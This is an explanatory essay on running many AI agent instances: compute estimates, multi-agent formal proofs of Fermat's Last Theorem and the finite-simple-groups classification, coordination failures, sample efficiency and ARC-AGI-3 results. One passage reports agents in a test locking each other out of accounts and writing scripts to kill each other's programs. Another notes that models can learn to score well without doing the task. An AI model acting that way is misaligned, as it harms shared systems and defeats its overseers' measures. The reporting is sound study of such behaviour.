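Every instance of a model has the same weights, so all instances have the same knowledge from training. A company needs only spare chips to run more instances, even a million of them, while a hospital that wants a second specialist has to find someone who spent years in training.

### Counting instances

The number of instances that can run at once is the available computation divided by the computation each one uses. Chips spend that computation on producing tokens, so it is easiest to count both in tokens:

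instances ≈ tokens per second from all the chips ÷ tokens per second for each instance

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the first of these numbers for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. The world had about 3.4 million of them at the end of 2025, roughly 40 percent of its AI computing power. Epoch AI imagined all of them running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and adjusted its theoretical speeds to match 111 real test runs of the model's predecessor. It assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing its totals by 35 gives the number of instances:

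| Input in each request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The first row has 40 times as many instances as the last because long inputs take up so much of a chip's time. Ordinary chat is closest to the first row. An agent partway through a long programming job is closer to the last, so 14 million is the more relevant figure for the work discussed below.

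Model size is a major uncertainty in the estimate of 14 million instances. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and fewer instances of a larger model could run. Running every instance at Fable 5.2's 103 tokens per second would cut the number to 5 million at most, because faster service also lowers total output. The number could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out 60 percent of the world's computing power and agents don't use tokens while they wait for programs to finish.

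The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would allow between 49 million and 1.9 billion instances by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The number of instances running can differ from the number of human workers they can match. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI's chips could do, counting only tasks that the models could manage. It put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted this to workers in two ways. The first assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, between 100,000 and a million, which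 gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, compared with 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer, but its 90 percent interval ran from 400,000 to 300 million.

Much of that wide range comes from not knowing how many tokens a model needs to do an hour of human work. Translation takes few, while debugging may take very many. Better data on chips would narrow the range only somewhat, because it wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

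### Independent copies and teams

Most copies that serve the public work independently. Each answers its own customer and doesn't need to coordinate with the others, so twice as many copies can serve twice as many customers. In repeated sampling, the copies also work independently, even though they all attempt the same problem.

Agents working as a team have to divide up a task, avoid doing the same part twice and make the parts fit together. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early example, in which Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Teams have since become much larger. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem for 88 hours,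 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares independent copies with a team, both looking for security flaws in open-source software. Anthropic assigned each independent agent a different section of code. The team's 45 agents shared a forum and could search 15 software projects however they liked. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

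With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million, while the team found 266 using 27 million, or about ten per million. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, and Anthropic had sent the independent agents to search only the core code. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, so the team's lead came largely from being free to choose where to look. The team seems to have used that freedom well, as its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so it is probably worth running both if the budget allows.

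Agents searching for flaws barely depend on each other, so if one misses a flaw, the others can carry on as before. An error in a long mathematical proof can do much more damage, because later steps rely on earlier ones.

### The first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalising it means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, with all the steps that human authors skip and much of the earlier work they rely on. Mathematicians began a joint effort to do this in 2024 and expected it to take years.

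In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August, using about 6 billion output tokens. The proof contained 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. No agent can keep a project of this size in its context window, so each needs a way to find out what the others have finished.

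Anthropic solved this by moving the agents to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind it, describes its central idea as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent that finds a statement too hard can split it into smaller ones. The platform records which statements depend on which, and other agents can request unproved statements that are ready to work on.

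Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so agents don't have to edit the same file and Lean can check each piece without rebuilding the whole project. Every statement has a description in ordinary language, which makes the statement easier to find and reuse.

The agents also checked one another's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that before an agent started work on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and that these checks caught several false statements early. They save a lot of work because an agent could otherwise spend days trying to prove something false. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's planned proof relied on a mistaken claim about the coefficients of certain functions. The second agent worked through an example, agreed and dropped the plan.

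The agents were worse at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major step. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

People contributed very little during the run. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group developed Prove2Me, occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon. Nobody wrote any mathematics for the agents, or any Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents built on some existing work, including 106 files they adapted from human projects.

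### The second run, with 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the original project, and wrote a proof one seventh as long.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with Lean, Mathlib and a file editor. Anthropic had tried putting whole teams on one machine, but more than half of its runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

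The agents coordinated through a shared code repository and an ordinary database, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The database can handle simultaneous entries from a thousand agents, so two agents can avoid claiming the same task without talking to each other. A team of 1,000 has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for each agent to keep all the others informed.

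Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers. It told the lead to divide up the work, and told the helpers to expect assignments and ask the lead if anything was unclear. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time. The lead couldn't have supervised all the helpers closely, because spending just a minute on each would have taken almost 17 hours, more than half of the run. Much of the coordination must have happened through the shared notes.

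| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days (264 hours) | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Output tokens per second, whole team | 6,300 | 19,400 |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Research model similar to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |

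### Where the ninefold speed-up came from

The second run was 9.2 times as fast (264 ÷ 28.7) because the second team wrote a third as many tokens at about 3.1 times the combined rate. A team's time is the number of tokens it writes divided by its combined rate, so the two factors multiply to give a speedup of a little over nine (3 × 3.1).

The first factor is weak evidence about the effect of team size, because the teams also differed in other ways. Anthropic gave the second team a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route and 47 lemmas (smaller supporting results) that the first run had already proved. The first team had to work out most of that itself. The second team also had a newer model, which may have wasted fewer tokens on failed attempts.

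The higher combined rate is more relevant, but part of it may also come from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new models generate output up to 30 percent faster than the 5.1 versions. If the second team got the full 30 percent, its larger size and any other differences account for the remaining factor of about 2.4.

If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred, the team grew more than tenfold while its combined rate only tripled. In the second run, each agent averaged about 19 tokens per second, less than a fifth of the 103 that Artificial Analysis measured for the released model. The agents probably spent much of the remaining time reading, waiting for Lean to check their work, or waiting for a task.

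The two published runs don't isolate the effect of team size. To do that, Anthropic would have to give the same model and the same list of statements to a team of, say, 50 agents. If that team took ten days, the extra agents in the second run would have been well worth having, but if it took 40 hours, most of them would have been close to useless.

They are better evidence that models now need less specialised help to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) noted that many teams relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that training would replace those prompts. The second Fermat team worked with a short prompt and general-purpose tools, which fits the prediction, although the supplied milestones also made the work easier to organise.

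### The classification of finite simple groups

An even larger formalisation, of the classification of finite simple groups, followed in October. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, and the classification lists them all. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians.

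Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked version of the theorem's proof. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean over 24 days. Most of the errors found in the published arguments were minor, such as typos and missing conditions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to work around.

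People had a larger part in this project than in either Fermat run. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and show the initial blueprint they gave the agents. The result is therefore evidence of what a company can do with a few dozen people and a few dozen agents, not of what agents can do alone.

The speed still surprised people who had been working on the same problem. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes FormaTheoria, a system that a team mostly from Tsinghua University used to formalise four major theorems on the way to the classification. In early September, one of the researchers said a complete formalisation was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced one within two months.

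### Tasks that do not divide

The Tsinghua project shows why a larger team of agents may not be much faster. Its proof network contained 30,298 statements, and the longest chain, in which each statement depended on the one before, had 458 levels. If each level takes ten minutes and agents must finish it before starting the next, the work takes at least 76 hours, however many agents there are.

The same numbers give a rough limit on the gain from working in parallel. With equally difficult statements:

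largest possible speed-up = all statements ÷ statements in the longest chain = 30,298 ÷ 458 ≈ 66

Han reports that running tasks in parallel made FormaTheoria 4.2 times as fast. It ran independent tasks at the same time but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time, which is safer but slower.

Writing out the statements in advance loosens the limit, because one agent can assume an earlier statement and use it to prove a later one while another agent works on the earlier statement. The list of 60 gave the helpers many places to start, which is another reason it was such a large advantage in the second Fermat run.

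*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, including single agents, on four sets of tasks. Every combination had a comparable budget, to keep teams from doing better simply by using more computation. Adding agents helped on tasks that could be split into separate parts, but could make results much worse on tasks whose steps had to be done in order, especially those that used many tools. The study's formula for predicting performance explained about half of the variation, so a company would still have to test a team on its own work.

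### What goes wrong as teams grow

Large programming projects have many connected parts, and the connections keep changing. Anthropic tested how well agents cope with this by asking teams of 10 to 80 to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. It measured the share of proposed changes that were merged into the shared code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, that share fell steeply as the teams grew. Teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

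Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent typically wrote nearly everything in its own files, which left little to conflict with. Sonnet 5 was the only model tested whose agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning the agents roles, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. Every team produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace that no human player could follow. Getting changes accepted is a useful measure of coordination, but not of the product's quality.

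Teams can also fail to use what their members know. In another test, Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts given to all four pointed to the wrong choice, and the decisive evidence was split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If the information fits in one context window, splitting it among a team may make the decision worse.

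Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, but models can avoid this mistake more easily. One instance can read all four files in seconds, whereas a hiring committee divides up the reading because nobody has time to do it all.

The worst conflicts came from giving agents incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Agents locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts to shut down each other's programs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of their runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

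### Mistakes that every copy makes

Identical copies also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a team of agents to create something impressive, with each agent choosing its own project, more than half chose one of two ideas. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

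When agents all make the same choice, the result can be much worse than a duplicate name. In one test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all submitted requests as fast as they could, up to 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but together they made the system almost unusable. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

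Shared mistakes also make copies less useful as reviewers. Suppose each copy has a 20 percent chance of missing an error. If five copies made independent mistakes, all five would miss it only about 0.03 percent of the time (0.2^5). But if the copies react identically in half of all cases and independently in the other half, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5 × 20 percent + 0.5 × 0.03 percent, or about 10 percent, and adding another thousand copies would barely reduce it.

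Lean greatly limits this problem in mathematics, since it rejects a faulty proof however many agents accept it. If the agents all believe a false intermediate statement, they lose time trying to prove it, but it can't get into the finished proof. This makes formalisation close to the best case for a large team of copies. A team writing a business plan has no equivalent check, and if the copies writing the plan overestimate demand for the product, the copies reviewing it probably will too.

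### Copies compared with colleagues

Copies have a large advantage over people in sharing knowledge. Suppose a project has a plan of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. At 238 words per minute, a person would need more than five hours to read it. Having a thousand people read it would cost almost $800,000 if each were paid $150 an hour, while a thousand instances of Fable 5.2 could read it for $800 at the standard price. The instances also don't need to be recruited, and adding more of them doesn't increase the cost of training the model.

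Writing the plan takes longer than reading it, about 16 minutes for one instance at 103 tokens per second. Anthropic points out that passing on its context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. People often spend an hour in a meeting because it can prevent a month of wasted work, but an agent that could finish a job in 16 minutes may do better to do the job than to explain it to another agent.

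People also become more specialised over the years, and colleagues learn whose judgment to trust. Anthropic notes that agents enter a team with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. A database can store some of that history, and the Fermat team used one to store tasks and notes. But a record of one instance's mistake is of limited use in choosing a replacement, because the replacement has the same weights and may well repeat it.

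A human engineering team usually includes someone who trained elsewhere and distrusts the obvious approach. Companies can get some of this variety by giving instances different documents and instructions, or by using models from several developers. For these reasons, Anthropic expects agents to behave less alike outside its tests than in them, but still much more alike than people facing the same situation.

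## How much experience models need to learn something new

A person who makes a mistake at work usually remembers it the next day. An instance of a language model can learn from a mistake during a job, but the next instance starts from the same weights.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each example or attempt. People who say that models learn slowly may mean that a model needs many words in training, many attempts in reinforcement learning or many examples within one task, or that it retains little of what it learns on the job. Models still need far more words and attempts than people do, and a day's work doesn't change their weights. Within a single task, however, the best models now need less experience than most people, at least in one well-studied kind of game.

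### Words read in training

The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest, limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times the BabyLM limit. Someone who read 238 words per minute for 16 hours a day would get through 4.2 billion words in 50 years, about 1/6,500 of Qwen3's total. The leading American companies don't publish how much text they train on.

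Models need some of the extra text because they learn a wider range of things than a person does. Qwen3's training text covered 119 languages and dialects, law, chemistry and a lot of computer code, and no 13-year-old knows all of that. Small models trained within BabyLM's limit pick up a good deal of grammar but not much knowledge.

Children also learn by seeing and acting. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, or about 115 trillion bytes over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text is 144 trillion bytes, so by this measure the child and the model take in similar amounts of data. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and blind children also learn to talk. Acting may matter more than the volume of data, because a child can ask what a word means or drop a spoon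 again to see what happens, while a model in this stage of training reads whatever text comes next.

Another objection is that evolution gave children a head start. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. That is far too few to list what an adult knows, but plenty to specify a good way of learning. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepted that evolution could explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. It is a weaker explanation for why people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning in general.

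### Attempts needed in reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, a checker typically marks each finished attempt as right or wrong. Such a mark carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result was predictable. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, then on average:

bits per attempt = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Average attempts until the first success |
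| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 |

An agent may write 100,000 tokens before its program passes or fails a test, and the result provides one bit of feedback or less. When a model trains on ordinary text, it gets feedback at every token, because training compares its prediction with the token that follows. At one bit per character, 100,000 tokens of English carry about 450,000 bits. Many of those bits are useless, such as the ones that record a stranger's surname, while the test result concerns exactly what the developer wants. The difference in useful information is therefore smaller than 450,000 to one, but it is still large.

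The mark also doesn't show which of the 100,000 tokens contributed to the result. The basic method makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, so if an agent spends an hour on a bad idea and then succeeds anyway, training reinforces the bad idea too. Training can separate good steps from bad ones only over many attempts, because good steps turn up more often in successes than in failures. Andrej Karpathy described the process on Patel's podcast in October 2025 as "sucking supervision through a straw". If every attempt at a problem fails, the marks are all the same and the model learns nothing from them.

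People seldom learn only from the final result. A student who gets a wrong answer can check the working and find the mistake. Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, before the game ends, that something went wrong. A teenager learning to drive can also sense how well it is going, and Sutskever estimated that about ten hours of practice is enough. Developers can give models a substitute for this sense by scoring individual steps, but the scores may be wrong, and a model can learn to score well without doing the task.

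Companies meet much of a model's need for experience by running thousands of attempts at once. This works well for proofs, since a computer can check a million of them far sooner than a person could. Learning which products sell is harder to do this way, because nobody can launch a million products to find out.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure learning within a single task. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019 along with a definition of general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. By November 2026, the best model had reached 98.5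 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the harder second one, according to *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

A small model can learn from three examples. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It trains on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes and solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

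ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 short games, each with several levels. A player sees the board and a list of the available actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games rely on ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting, so knowing a lot of facts shouldn't help. The player has to try something, work out what happened, guess the goal and then reach it. Later levels often add a new mechanism to the old ones.

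ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person got one try at each game they saw. At least two people finished each game, so ARC Prize calls the test 100 percent solvable by humans, though that doesn't mean a typical person can finish all of it. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Everyone who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 people who tried another did.

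The score for a level depends on how many actions the player used, not on how long the player thought:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

besthub.dev's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives a worked example in which a player who needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 percent on the level, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. An unfinished level scores nothing. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human as the baseline and capped each level at 100 percent. It later switched to the median of the people who completed the level and raised the cap to 115 percent, so that one bad level wouldn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize says the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

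### From under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37 percent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of games played by those two newer models, which had also scored under half a percent. The models often identified what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 correctly described one game as involving mirror images, but then mistook it for Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

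Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding why its actions worked. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Acting on that belief happened to work in the first level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept relying on the same theory and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5 percent around the start of June and used up ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit on 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

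Part of the remaining gap came from the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model write notes for itself but discards its reasoning after each action, so the model remembers only its notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the model kept its reasoning and condensed it when it got long. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

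Chollet responded, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format is not. ARC Prize has since reported results from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses each company's own way of preserving reasoning. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves.

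ARC Prize measured the scores below itself, and since at least May it has tested models on unpublished games. The standard-harness figures for October and November are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
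| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize doesn't name the harness behind Fable's 97.7 percent in its list of results, but it must be the adapter, since Fable scored 81.2 percent with the standard harness. The harness can change the ranking as well as the score. Fable leads when models have only their notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when they keep their reasoning.

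A separate contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware uses different games, so its scores don't belong in the table. Faisal reports that the winner scored 72.56 percent on the contest's private games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. The entry ran an openly available model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without training the model's weights on the test games. Its agents tested their guesses in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts.

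### Thinking instead of trying

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize also reports that it was wrong to expect, before the launch, that models would still need more actions than people even if they eventually finished the games.

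Astra did this by inventing an algebra-like shorthand in each game for where objects were and how they interacted, then using it to plan a whole sequence of moves before making any of them. Moves tried out in its notes don't count as actions. One of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms.

Careful thought also makes each real action more informative. Suppose ten possible rules fit everything a player has seen. Testing them one at a time takes more than five actions on average to find the right one. A player who works out what each rule predicts can choose actions that each eliminate about half of the remaining rules, and so needs only three or four.

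This takes a lot of thinking, but models write fast enough to do it before every action, which can help them learn from fewer actions within a task. At 103 tokens per second, a model that writes 3,000 tokens before each action takes 29 seconds per action. Someone typing 50 words per minute would need 45 minutes to write the same amount. The people in the study got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so they had about ten minutes for a whole game.

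The costs fit this explanation. With the adapter, the whole test cost $23,457 with Astra's reasoning set to "none" and $17,332 at maximum effort, presumably because Astra took fewer actions when it thought more about each one. But Astra scored 96.7 percent even on the "none" setting, so a good memory of the game seems to matter more than thinking longer before each move. Across games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because without it Astra had to keep working out things it had already understood.

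People might also have used fewer actions if they had tried to. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games, not for saving moves, and pressing a key is a quick way to find out what it does. They also had no scratch pad. The 96 percent therefore shows that Astra needs less experience than people normally use, but not that it needs less than the minimum they could manage with.

Astra wasn't a beginner at learning games either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions targeted training as a possible reason for the jump in July, and developers could certainly have trained models on similar games. That would make the result less surprising but not worthless, since the tested games were still new. The human players also had a head start from evolution, and many of them must have grown up with video games.

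Astra's best score on the test cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of 55 games. ARC Prize paid people $115 per session, about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finished 42 percent of the games, as they did on the public ones, ARC Prize paid about $35 per finished game, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. ARC Prize also calculates that a person's brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of energy per game, but comparing that with OpenAI's price isn't very useful, because the price has to cover chips and staff as well as electricity.

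The games are also unusually well suited to a player who thinks for a long time. They wait for the next move, whereas a driver in traffic can't stop for 29 seconds to plan the next turn of the wheel. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, found the symbolic notes impressive but thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks.

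### What a model keeps after the job

By the time Astra finishes a game, it has learned the rules, but a new instance given the same game the next day has to learn them again unless it has the first instance's notes. The lack of continual learning, meaning learning that continues after training and lasts, was central to two well-known arguments in 2025.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that models may do a task quite well on the first day but don't improve with experience as people do. A new employee is often not much use for the first few months, but becomes valuable by learning from failures and picking up how the workplace operates. Patel compared using models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and is sent away, after which the teacher writes better instructions for the next. He argued that no student would learn to play this way, however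 good the instructions became.

Sutskever argued that models' training carries over poorly to new work. In his example, one student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while another practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that models resemble the first, with even more practice, which would explain why they did so well on tests but kept making silly mistakes in ordinary use. He therefore imagined a superintelligence as something like a very capable 15-year-old who doesn't know every job but can quickly learn any of them.

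Training a model further on each day's work tends to damage its old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A day's work also contains few clear signs of success for the model to learn from. Keeping separate weights for every customer would lose much of the saving from batching, where one reading of the weights serves many customers at once, though small sets of extra weights can reduce that loss. A model that changed every night would also be hard to test for safety.

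The models of 2026 mostly rely on notes. Agents keep files, as Frieder's did, and harnesses condense old conversations. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. A new employee who hears and reads 20,000 words in a working day would fill it in less than eight weeks, while still fairly new to the job. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

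The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken the saxophone argument somewhat. The standard harness is close to Patel's music lesson, since only written notes pass from one action to the next. Fable 5.2 still scored 81.2 percent, so notes can evidently convey much of what a model needs. But it scored 16.5 points higher when it kept its reasoning, and a game that takes a person ten minutes is much easier to write notes about than a year in an accounts department.

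### One copy's lesson

Patel also said that if models could learn on the job, their developer could collect what different copies had learned in different jobs and give all of it to every copy. This would be an advantage over employees, because when one person learns something, their colleagues still don't know it.

Copying what one model has learned could make up for a good deal of inefficiency in learning. Suppose a person needs ten attempts to learn a procedure and a model needs 1,000. A company that trains 1,000 employees needs 10,000 attempts in total, while a company that uses 1,000 copies of the model needs only 1,000, because it can train the model once and copy the result. The second company needs a tenth as many attempts per worker, even though the model took a hundred times as many attempts to learn the procedure as a person would.

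Copies of a model can already share what they learn through notes, which takes seconds. Sharing it through the weights normally has to wait until the developer trains a new version. Much of what people learn at work is also useless elsewhere or confidential. Knowing which of two managers to ask about invoices helps in only one office, and a bank wouldn't want another bank to get what its model learned about a client. Sharing also spreads any wrong lessons a copy draws.

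### Patel's change of mind

In a 2025 interview, Patel gave a 60 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast. By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

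Patel changed course while still believing that models couldn't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, Patel repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel said it would be "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all office work.

Patel did change position on how much a model can do without those abilities. Models had solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, although there was little sign that they could come up with deep questions of their own. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and settling conjectures is only part of that. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training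 cheaper or the model smarter, and it can measure both. As an example, Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

If Patel is right, models could take over AI research while still being poor at learning an ordinary job, and they would then presumably look for better ways of learning, among other things. As evidence that this has started, Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

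The argument seems strongest for research that consists of many small experiments. But some ideas show a benefit only in a very large training run, and no company can pay for thousands of those, so a researcher who learns more from each failure would still have an advantage in testing such ideas.

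## Original results in mathematics and computer science

Results in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. Mathematics is also a good place to look for quality superintelligence, because a proof is either right or wrong and the history of a famous problem shows who tried to solve it and failed. But a machine can find a correct proof without being cleverer than a mathematician, either by working faster or by running thousands of instances that try different approaches until one succeeds.

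### Telling quality from speed and numbers

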